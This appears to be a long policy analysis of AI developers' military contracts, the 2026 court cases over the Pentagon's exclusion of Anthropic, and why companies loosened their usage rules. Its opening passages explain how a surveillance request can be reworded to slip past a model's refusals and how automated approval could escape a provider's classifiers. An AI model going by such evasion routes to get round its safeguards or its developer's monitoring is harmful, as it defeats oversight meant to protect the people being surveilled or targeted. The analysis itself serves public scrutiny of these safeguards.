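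A refusal works best when the request itself reveals the harm, as with a request for a nerve agent recipe. But an analyst who wants to know who visited a mosque in Tulsa could leave out the word "mosque" and ask which phones were at one set of coordinates on Friday and at another on Sunday. A model trained to refuse every such search would also refuse one meant to trace a foreign courier.

Monitoring can catch some patterns that a model misses when it judges one request at a time, such as the same search repeated every Friday, and a developer can update a classifier without retraining the model. But if the contract lets the Pentagon generate target lists, an alert for each list won't help the developer find misuse. A classifier could also mistakenly block a request in the middle of an attack.

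Cleared engineers could notice things that no software records. An engineer at a command headquarters might hear that officers approve fifty targets at a time without opening the files. But the contract obtained by The Intercept describes OpenAI's engineers as people who help government staff install and use the system. Their job is to make the customer successful, which makes it awkward for them to report on that customer, and a handful of people cannot follow a thousand strikes a day. OpenAI also promises to have cleared safety researchers "in the loop", but it does not say that they can see every use or stop one.

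### Updates and termination

Michael had warned that Anthropic might change Claude's behaviour during a war. Ramasamy answered that there was no back door or "kill switch", and that Anthropic could supply an update only if the government and its cloud provider approved, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026).

The District Court's description of the process supports him. A deployed model does not change by itself, and nobody can patch it like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a replacement. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test the replacement with prompts that imitate real work, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

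The developer still has some influence over the next version. The D.C. Circuit made this point in a reply quoted in Bot Mutiny, which said that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". A military that wants the newest model has to take the training that comes with it. Anthropic could, for example, train a new Claude to refuse to rank human targets. The Pentagon would probably find this in testing and could then keep the old version, but it would fall behind. A developer can therefore use updates to influence what a military does next year, but not to stop an operation that has already begun.

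A developer's last resort is to terminate the contract. OpenAI says it could do this if the government broke the terms, but it would first need to learn of the breach. Ending the contract also may not end the use. Central Command used Claude in Iran the day after Trump's order of 27 February to phase it out, even though the government itself wanted to stop using the model. In the post announcing the order, Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. A developer that tried to withdraw its model during a war could expect at least that much pressure.

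OpenAI may be better placed, since it runs part of the system. But in March the Pentagon told the court that it was working with cloud companies to prevent Anthropic's leaders from making "unilateral changes" to Claude. The Pentagon would probably want similar protection against any supplier it depended on.

### A model in the cloud and a weapon elsewhere

OpenAI limits the military to models that run in the cloud. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon "would require edge deployment", which means running the model on the weapon itself or on hardware near it. The restriction therefore does not depend on anybody noticing a breach.

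Anthropic had already rejected this argument. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, citing a source familiar with the talks, reports a proposal that the Pentagon promise to keep Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons. The model could then prepare intelligence before an operation without making any decision to kill. Anthropic replied that the line between cloud and edge was more of a gradient. Drones can now belong to networks that include cloud data centres, and militaries will want to keep them connected because a better connection gives them access to a more capable model. Hvylya, relaying the same report, noted that OpenAI accepted a very similar arrangement hours later.

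Suppose a surveillance drone sends video to a data centre, where a large model identifies a vehicle as a missile launcher and sends its coordinates to an armed drone thirty kilometres away. A small program on the armed drone steers it to the target, where it explodes. No human has decided on the attack, so the drone and the data centre together form a fully autonomous weapon, even though the large model runs only in the cloud. The on-board program need not come from OpenAI. The Intercept cites a New York Times report from August on fully autonomous drones that run machine learning software on Nvidia chips.

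OpenAI's claim that autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment" is too strong in general, though it holds for weapons that must keep choosing targets after an enemy has jammed their link. Limiting the model to the cloud also lets OpenAI's classifiers screen requests, which is probably the limit's main value.

Maven shows that keeping a model in the cloud, rather than on a weapon, does little to prevent its use in an autonomous weapon. By most accounts, Claude helped choose targets in Iran while running in a classified cloud, away from the weapons. Only an officer's click to approve each target kept the system from being an autonomous weapon. If the Pentagon replaced the click with a script that approved every target above a certain score, the model could still receive exactly the same requests, and OpenAI's classifiers might not flag anything. To detect the change, OpenAI would need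 a record of who approved each strike, and none of the contract language it has published gives it a right to one.

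## Court rulings on the exclusion of Anthropic, March to December 2026

On 9 March 2026 Anthropic challenged its exclusion in federal courts in San Francisco and Washington. It won most of the San Francisco case in August and lost the Washington case in September.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic needed two cases because Hegseth had used two laws. As Parloff explained on the legal site Lawfare, the California case concerns a designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The Washington case concerns a second designation, made at about the same time under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress required challenges under the 2018 Act to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, and Anthropic invoked that provision in its petition (2026). In California the company could also challenge the posts in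 which Trump and Hegseth had ordered everyone to stop dealing with it.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin, sitting alone | Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (the 2018 Act) |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin suspends the orders | 8 April: the judges refuse to suspend the exclusion |
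| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins on most claims | 25 September: Anthropic loses 2-1 |

Both laws cover sabotage and malicious functions hidden in a product. But § 3252 requires an adversary who may "otherwise subvert" a system, while the 2018 Act covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. A stubborn American supplier fits the second definition more easily. That helps explain the different results, though the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted.

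### The March injunction

On 26 March Judge Lin blocked the government from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. Civilian agencies could use Claude again, and the government could not enforce Hegseth's ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers by lawful means. It also did not affect the designation under the 2018 Act. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension, and it complied for five months. Lin later counted this against the government because it had identified no harm from the injunction despite having plenty of time to do so.

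### Retaliation for public criticism

On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response.

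The government argued that nothing said in connection with a contract negotiation was protected. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had been discussing how far the government should use AI for surveillance and weapons, which is a matter of public concern. She relied largely on officials' own statements to determine the government's motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written in his memo that the company's hostility in the press was part of the risk.

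The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. This was its best defence, since the Pentagon had objected to the restrictions in private months earlier. Lin rejected it, noting that the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Officials had raised a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public. The government's lawyers had also said that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract's terms. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the punishment by signing.

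The last of these points seems too strong. A supplier that willingly accepts a customer's terms gives the customer some reason to trust it, even if it could still cheat. The timing is better evidence, and so is the email Michael sent a day after the designation, in which he told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal.

At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin wrote that the law already forbids ending a contract for that reason.

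### Notice, sabotage and the wrong official

Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. It had publicly labeled Anthropic a danger and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first explaining why or letting the company respond. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. An earlier hearing could have made a difference, because the company could have shown Michael that it had no way to disable Claude during an operation.

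Lin drew here on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have warned Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before listing it as a "Chinese military company".

The designation also failed under § 3252 itself. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Hegseth had also sent congressional committees six identical notices that lacked the required discussion of milder measures. The Pentagon's own rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the official negotiating the contract, wrote it instead, so the assessment came from someone who had spent three months arguing with the company.

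The government did not defend Hegseth's order that military contractors end all business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. Anthropic lost a separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and some claims against agencies such as NASA that had taken no final action.

Lin set the designation aside and granted a permanent injunction against the government's orders. But she wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Anthropic would have had few grounds to sue if the Pentagon had simply ended the company's contract in February and bought from OpenAI.

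Thayer (2026) criticized the judgment in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He agreed with Lin that the government cannot end a court's review by invoking "national security". But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to find another supplier, which Lin allowed, but it does not explain why the Treasury also had to stop using Claude.

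### The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay

Anthropic asked the court in Washington for a stay, an order suspending the exclusion until the court had decided whether it was lawful. The judges refused on 8 April. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasted their four-page ruling with Lin's 43-page ruling in March. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

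Anthropic had warned that it could lose billions of dollars, which is hard to call contained. But by April Lin had already suspended the broadest orders, so the remaining exclusion mainly threatened the company's Pentagon work. Anthropic also argued that the case mattered to every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes, according to *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026).

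The April order did not settle whether the exclusion was lawful, and the judges agreed to hear the case quickly. More than a dozen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only outside brief that the D.C. Circuit listed as supporting the Pentagon.

The argument on 19 May went badly for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas worried the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both also doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth, but Henderson openly criticised his decision.

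### The ruling of 25 September

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems by its own staff or contractors posed a risk that the 2018 Act covers.

The majority's reasoning about design avoids the weakness that Lin had found in Michael's memo, because it does not depend on Anthropic having a secret switch inside a model that the Pentagon was already using. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges pointed to the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude and to a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation under way abroad. A company that objects to some lawful uses could design the next Claude to refuse them, and on this view the Pentagon could reasonably treat that as a risk.

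This fear is more realistic than that of a remote shutdown, because developers decide what their models refuse. But the Pentagon's tests of each new model would probably catch such a change. The same reasoning could also apply to any developer. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from other developers mainly in having disagreed with the Pentagon about acceptable uses.

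The majority thought it was not a judge's job to weigh the risks. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance them.

On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. The judges had already named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus in April (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Lin had considered a somewhat different motive, anger at Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the talks. The Pentagon could have wanted to punish that criticism even if it was indifferent to Anthropic's views on regulation. Lin also had more evidence of hostility, since she was reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's posts as well as a designation.

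The two courts also differed on notice. The 2018 Act normally gives a supplier a chance to respond before an agency excludes it, but allows the agency to act first when national security is urgent. The majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision. The Pentagon answered Anthropic's request for reconsideration by early June, evidently leaving the exclusion in place. The claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with the 180 days the Pentagon gave itself to remove Claude. The Pentagon could reply that removal was slow because it depended on Claude so heavily, and that this dependence was part of the danger.

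Henderson dissented. Republican presidents appointed all three judges (George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, and Trump appointed the two in the majority), so the split was not along party lines. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argued that Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. This criticism has some force for a word like "manipulate", which can mean any deliberate change or only an underhand one. Under the broader meaning, a developer that openly trains its model to refuse a task could qualify as a supply chain risk.

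### What a supplier can still refuse

Suppose a developer sells a language model to a shipbuilder, which uses it in radar software for the navy. The developer's contract forbids using the model to analyse bulk data on Americans, and the Pentagon wants the clause removed.

Under Lin's judgment, Anthropic can keep the clause and defend it publicly. The Pentagon can buy a different model, but it cannot punish Anthropic for its criticism by ordering the Treasury to stop using its product or by forbidding an army supplier from using it for customer service.

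The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon go further within its own supply chain. If officials consider the clause unacceptable and fear that the developer will build the restriction into its next model, they can probably make the shipbuilder remove the model from the radar software. A supplier that insists on a restriction therefore risks losing the whole defence market, including sales through other contractors. But the court did not endorse Hegseth's wider boycott, and the boot company can still use the model for its customers.

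It is unclear how much the supplier's safeguards matter. A developer with only a contractual limit could argue that its model will do whatever the Pentagon asks and so poses no technical risk. A developer that has also trained its model to refuse would find this harder to argue. The reasoning may therefore penalise developers for making their restrictions effective.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, called the decision troubling. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argued that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling does not require that, but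 a contractor may find it easier to stop using Claude than to prove that none of its output reached a Pentagon system.

### The cost of leaving Claude

The Pentagon had not finished moving its classified work off Claude when its 180 days ran out at the start of September, although Trump had said the department did not need the product.

The cost of excluding Anthropic is hard to estimate in dollars. The government had to test and approve new models, and companies that had built Claude into their products for the military had to re-engineer them. Trade associations told the California court that their members had also had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

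The government did not want to lose Anthropic's technology entirely. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. The District Court cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was apparently adopting a new Anthropic model while the others were removing the old ones. The NSA may have had an exemption, but its apparent adoption of Mythos makes the claim that Anthropic could not be trusted harder to believe.

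Anthropic told Lin that if all the orders stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers had told it they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

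These were Anthropic's own estimates, but its revenue grew in the spring. Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction had by then suspended most of the orders. The company's losses so far are probably well below the worst case, but the September ruling makes the loss of its Pentagon-related business more likely to last.

### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc. In mid-November the court's docket still listed the case as open.

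Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant few such requests. Even if the full court rehears the case, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude in the meantime unless the court also suspends the designation, which the panel refused to do in April.

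In California, both sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal of the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment has replaced that injunction, so the paused appeal probably matters little now, and the government would need to file a new appeal to overturn the judgment. If the appeals court for California upheld Lin's finding of retaliation while the D.C. Circuit's September ruling stood, two appeals courts would have reached different conclusions about the same dispute, and the Supreme Court would have more reason to hear it.

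## What caused the changes: customers, rivals, politics or new reasons

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already loosened their rules before the Trump administration took office in January 2025. The government's willingness to punish companies for saying no, as it did by excluding Anthropic, therefore can't explain all the changes since 2024. Four explanations seem plausible, and each should leave different evidence.

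- If customers asked and developers complied, a request or threat should come before each change, and the developer should give up roughly what the customer wanted.
- If developers were looking for a market, they should have changed their rules before anyone asked and then gone looking for buyers.
- If rivals made restraint costly, the changes should come in clusters, and latecomers should accept terms about as loose as those already on offer.
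- If developers changed their minds because of better models, the war in Ukraine or competition with China, each change should follow whatever persuaded them. They should also keep any limit that the new reason does not affect, even when keeping it is expensive.

### Eleven changes and who asked for them

Between January 2024 and July 2026, five developers loosened their limits on government work at least eleven times.

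| Date and developer | What it loosened | Next known defence deal | Who asked | Reason given | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024, OpenAI | Ban on "military and warfare" | Anduril, 11 months later | Nobody known | Clarity, and room for useful projects | Market |
| June 2024, Anthropic | Tracking rule, for foreign intelligence analysis | Palantir, 5 months later | Nobody known | Governments have missions and legal powers that others lack | Market or new reasons |
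| Nov 2024, Meta | Military ban, for the US and close allies | Fourteen partners, same day | Nobody known | The world's open standard should be American | Market |
| Feb 2025, Google | Pledges on weapons and surveillance | Pentagon contract, 5 months later | Nobody known | Democracies should lead in AI | New reasons or rivals |
| June 2025, Anthropic | Refusals of classified material, in Claude Gov | Pentagon contract, 1 month later | Agencies, through feedback | The needs of national security users | Customers |
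| Sept 2025, Meta | Military ban, for more allies | None known | Nobody known | Allies can run Llama on their own systems | Market |
| Jan–Feb 2026, Anthropic | Most remaining limits, as an offer | None | The Pentagon | To keep serving the Pentagon | Customers |
| Feb 2026, xAI | Any say over lawful uses | Same agreement | The Pentagon | None known | Customers |
| Feb 2026, OpenAI | Weapons ban, for the Pentagon | Same agreement | The Pentagon | To calm the dispute | Customers and rivals |
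| Apr 2026, Google | Any veto over lawful uses | Same agreement | The Pentagon | Responsible support for national security | Customers and rivals |
| July 2026, OpenAI | Public position on targeting | Followed the February deal by 5 months | The Pentagon was already a customer | To explain its criteria | Customers |

OpenAI's rewrite of October 2025 does not clearly belong among them, because it tightened some rules while adding the approval clause.

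The causes changed fairly clearly in 2025. Nobody outside the companies is known to have asked for the first four changes, but government customers had a part in all but one of the later ones. Agencies may have asked for the early changes in private, since OpenAI was already talking to the government about veterans' suicide in January 2024 and intelligence services do not publish what they want to buy.

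The time between a rule change and a deal is limited evidence of why the rule changed. OpenAI's partnership with Anduril came eleven months after it dropped the ban, perhaps because the company had no buyer in mind when it changed the rule, or because defence deals take a long time. Meta's case is easier to interpret because one of its partners had built Llama into an internal platform before the announcement.

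The reasons companies state may also be misleading. In February 2026 Google told the Pentagon that it was leaving the drone-swarm contest for lack of "resourcing", although the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's report on the records, quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). If Google can hide an ethical reason this way, companies can presumably also use ethical reasons to hide commercial ones.

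### A market before anyone asked

AI companies were interested in working with the Pentagon well before 2024. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms of all sizes and concluded that the industry saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer. The Pentagon's contract law and purchasing procedures were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Bowne, a military lawyer, was looking for ways to attract such firms, and the study did not focus on developers of large language models. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's ban was at odds with the views of much of the industry even before the company dropped it.

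Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) also attributes much of the initiative to the companies, describing how Silicon Valley firms remade defence contracting and then got the Pentagon to spend. This account fits the 2024 changes better than one in which a customer demanded them. OpenAI dropped its ban for everyone, which is more than a single customer would have needed, and Meta had partners in place before it announced the waiver.

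Investors also saw a market. Venture capital investment in American defence technology start-ups grew more than tenfold between 2019 and 2024, to about $3 billion, according to Noema's *Silicon Valley Goes To War*. The research institute Chatham House cites an estimate that such start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the total for 2024. It attributes the growth largely to expected government spending and interest in what AI can do on the battlefield.

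### How much rivals mattered

Meta's waiver, Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and OpenAI's with Anduril all came within about a month in late 2024, and Google dropped its pledges two months later. This clustering would be expected if each company feared being left behind. The presidential election of 5 November 2024 could also explain it, but the companies evidently wanted this work whoever won. Meta announced its waiver the day before the vote, and Anthropic and Palantir must have been preparing their deal for some time.

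There is little direct evidence from 2024 that one developer changed its rules because another had, but there is more from 2026. Axios reported that by mid-February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their unclassified Pentagon work. The Pentagon could therefore point to three more flexible suppliers when negotiating with Anthropic. Emil Michael later called the eight agreements of May a "counterstatement" to the dispute with Anthropic.

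The Internet Governance Project, a research group, concluded that a willing competitor can immediately undercut a company that sets limits on principle. That seems true of OpenAI's agreement, which came on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The agreement also helped Google, the next company in line. According to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Google could argue that others had accepted the same standard and that refusing it carried legal and business risks.

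The demand for any lawful use came from the Pentagon, not from rivalry between its suppliers, though the Pentagon then used that rivalry to get them to agree. Turner, who wanted Google to refuse, concedes that xAI would have accepted anyway. He thinks Google could perhaps have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown some independence earlier. Nobody tried this, so it is hard to know whether it would have worked, and OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from even discussing terms with Anthropic.

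The Pentagon also had a reason to want the same clause from every supplier. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for the problem that a company can change what a military is able to decide through its policies, updates or withdrawal of service. Getting the clause from one supplier does little to solve this if the Pentagon depends heavily on another that refuses it. That would explain why the Pentagon pressed Anthropic hardest, even though Anthropic had done more classified work than any rival.

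### Ukraine, China and better models

Of the new reasons, the war in Ukraine fits the dates worst. If it changed minds at Meta and Anthropic, it did so slowly. Russia invaded in February 2022, but Meta wrote the widest military ban of any developer about seventeen months later, in July 2023, and Anthropic banned battlefield management two months after that.

The war in Ukraine may still have influenced the changes, because evidence about AI in combat built up over time. The Internet Governance Project says that autonomous detection and strike systems there have hit targets at three to four times the usual rate, with fewer human losses. Amodei has said he supports the partly autonomous weapons used there. However, the 2024 changes mostly covered intelligence analysis, paperwork and planning, which a developer could allow without lessons from drone warfare.

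Competition with China explains the changes somewhat better. Meta and Google both stated or implied that it was a reason. But Chinese competition was already well known in 2023, when most of these limits were new.

Better models give developers a more convincing reason to revise a rule. A ban on military use prevents little useful work when a model can only draft letters, and much more when it can read a thousand intelligence reports. But better models support different changes at different companies. They helped with foreign intelligence analysis, which Anthropic began allowing in 2024, but Anthropic still prohibited fully autonomous weapons in 2026 because it considered its models too unreliable. Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance whether or not its models were reliable enough for either.

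Among AI executives, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has the change of mind that is easiest to follow. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that the laboratory's technology would not serve military purposes. Hassabis later tried and failed to get DeepMind a separate legal structure. In a passage Turner quotes from the book *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis describes moving "from idealist to realist" and concluding that trust and involvement in decisions work better than formal limits. In a separate interview, he said Google had updated its position partly because the world had become much more dangerous and democratic values might not win.

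So Hassabis stopped believing that a company can stay out of military work. He also stopped believing that rules written years ahead are a good way to control that work, and only this second change came from experience inside Google. His distrust of fixed rules makes the removal of the pledges easier to understand than the argument about democracies does alone, because someone with that distrust has little reason to replace a pledge with a narrower one.

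Hassabis also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", and that they had always rested on weighing benefits against harms. Turner replies that this cannot be true because Google had removed explicit prohibitions, and he is right that the text changed. The remark is also an odd account of Google's motives, because Hassabis had just told the interviewer how geopolitics led the company to change its position.

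### What the Pentagon's money was worth

The simplest market explanation is that AI developers loosened their rules for the money. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026), a review of Nick Srnicek's book *Silicon Empires*, introduces the subject by calling the prospect of lavish Pentagon funding "too tempting to refuse".

The known contracts do not support this. A ceiling of $200 million over two years comes to at most $100 million a year, or $25 million a quarter. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron reported that OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, and the Financial Times verified the figure. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Deutscher's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue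 surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) reports growth of 1,127% from a year earlier, which implies revenue of about $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Most the contract could pay in that time | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $100 million | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, July to September 2025 | About $1.4 billion | $25 million | 1.8% |
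| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $25 million | 0.15% |

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year by the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At that rate it takes in $100 million in about eleven hours. That sum is even smaller relative to the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was about $350 billion in 2024. It would have mattered more to xAI, the youngest of the four contractors. Meta let the armed forces download Llama for free.

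These figures are ceilings, but they leave out whatever the companies earned through Palantir, Amazon and other contractors. The shares would also have been higher in 2024, when the first rules changed, because the companies were smaller. Anthropic in particular could not have known in June 2024 that its revenue would grow so fast.

A company can also accept a small contract in the hope of winning a large one later. This version of the market explanation is reasonable and fits the nominal prices that developers offered civilian agencies in 2025. But it depends on sales that had not yet happened, so the revenue figures cannot confirm it.

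### Access and the cost of refusing

AI developers benefit from access to the government even when a contract earns them little. The prototype agreements of July 2025 came with briefings on military needs and a chance to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. That summer the Army also made several technology executives, including some from Meta and OpenAI, lieutenant colonels in the reserve. They were barred from projects involving their own employers but would have direct input into military strategy, according to Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military*.

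According to Public Seminar (2026), Srnicek attributes the shift to alliances between states and companies, in which both profit and power matter. His own account gives such ties more weight than Jacobin's line about funding does. A developer that needs electricity for data centres, permission to export its models and favourable treatment of its mergers has several reasons to stay on good terms with Washington that matter more than a $100 million contract.

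Anthropic estimated that refusing the Pentagon's terms could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, though the disputed contract was worth at most $200 million. The threat of such losses probably explains more about why other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms in 2026 than the contracts themselves do. Shortly after the ban, Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) said the dispute showed how far the administration would go to make large technology companies "fall in line".

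Turner had predicted in a memo that Google would give in, although senior managers kept telling him it would not sign. He cited its many government contracts, the antitrust cases against it and its record of complying when the stakes were lower. Google did sign, which supports his reasoning, but it might also have signed because its leaders wanted to. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, suggested a similar reason for the pledges it dropped in February 2025. He said the company might have feared that the administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, but stressed that he was speculating and had no inside information.

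The January and June 2024 changes came under President Biden, so fear of the Trump administration can't explain them. No official is known to have threatened OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta before they loosened their rules that year.

### Why Anthropic gave way in 2024 and refused in 2026

Anthropic loosened its rules in 2024, when it had nothing to lose by refusing, and held firm in 2026, which is the reverse of what we would expect if customers' power were the main cause.

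The most likely reason is that Anthropic was giving up different things each time. The 2024 exception covered foreign intelligence analysis and kept the bans on weapons and domestic surveillance. In early 2026 Anthropic gave up most of its other limits under pressure, so a customer's demands did influence it. It kept two restrictions, which it defended by arguing that models were unreliable and privacy law was outdated. This is roughly how a company would behave if it wanted the business but had some limits it would not drop.

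Anthropic also later described its early work more broadly. In its statement after Hegseth's announcement, it said it had "supported American warfighters since June 2024", but its June 2024 announcement was about intelligence analysis. Either the company was more willing to serve military customers in 2024 than it sounded, or it had reason to sound more willing in 2026.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the refusal as a test that Anthropic's founding commitments and published safety rules had prepared it to face, and calls it the most consequential decision the company has made. This account is plausible but generous, because Anthropic also had commercial reasons to refuse. Axios reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Anthropic engineers were uneasy about working with the Pentagon at all. The company competes for a small pool of researchers. Many of those it employs joined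 because of its reputation for safety, and losing them could easily cost more than $100 million a year.

*Pathways to AGI* leaves open whether commercial gains could make up for the lost government revenue. So far, growth has been much larger than the loss. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, immediately after the designation, though a court had by then suspended most of the orders against it. Some of the harm may never appear in the accounts. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)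 reports a similar warning about the government's attitude to the company.

On 26 February, when the Pentagon was threatening to use the law to take the technology, Amodei could not have foreseen the growth that followed. The good results therefore do not show that his refusal was a commercial calculation, which would have been very risky.

Anthropic remained interested in government work. Days after the designation, it hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm close to the Trump administration, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Ben's Bites' *Anthropic hired Ballard Partners*. The American Prospect later reported that Anthropic was advertising a job in "National Security Sales".

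### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025, Microsoft cut off part of a military customer's service, which one would not expect from a company facing a demanding customer or a rival willing to serve that customer.

On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft had said in May that its reviews found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the report, Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibited the reported use, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

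The investigators reviewed Microsoft's own accounts, emails and internal documents rather than the customer's files, because Microsoft considered opening those files a breach of privacy. On 25 September, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that this evidence supported parts of The Guardian's story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions. According to Lawfare, Microsoft executives told Israeli officials that the company was "not in the business of facilitating the mass surveillance of civilians".

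Microsoft cut off the Israeli military unit even though the unit could turn to a rival. The unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to intelligence sources cited by Davies and Abraham (2025) in *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology*. Someone at Microsoft could have argued that cutting the unit off would protect nobody and only lose a customer.

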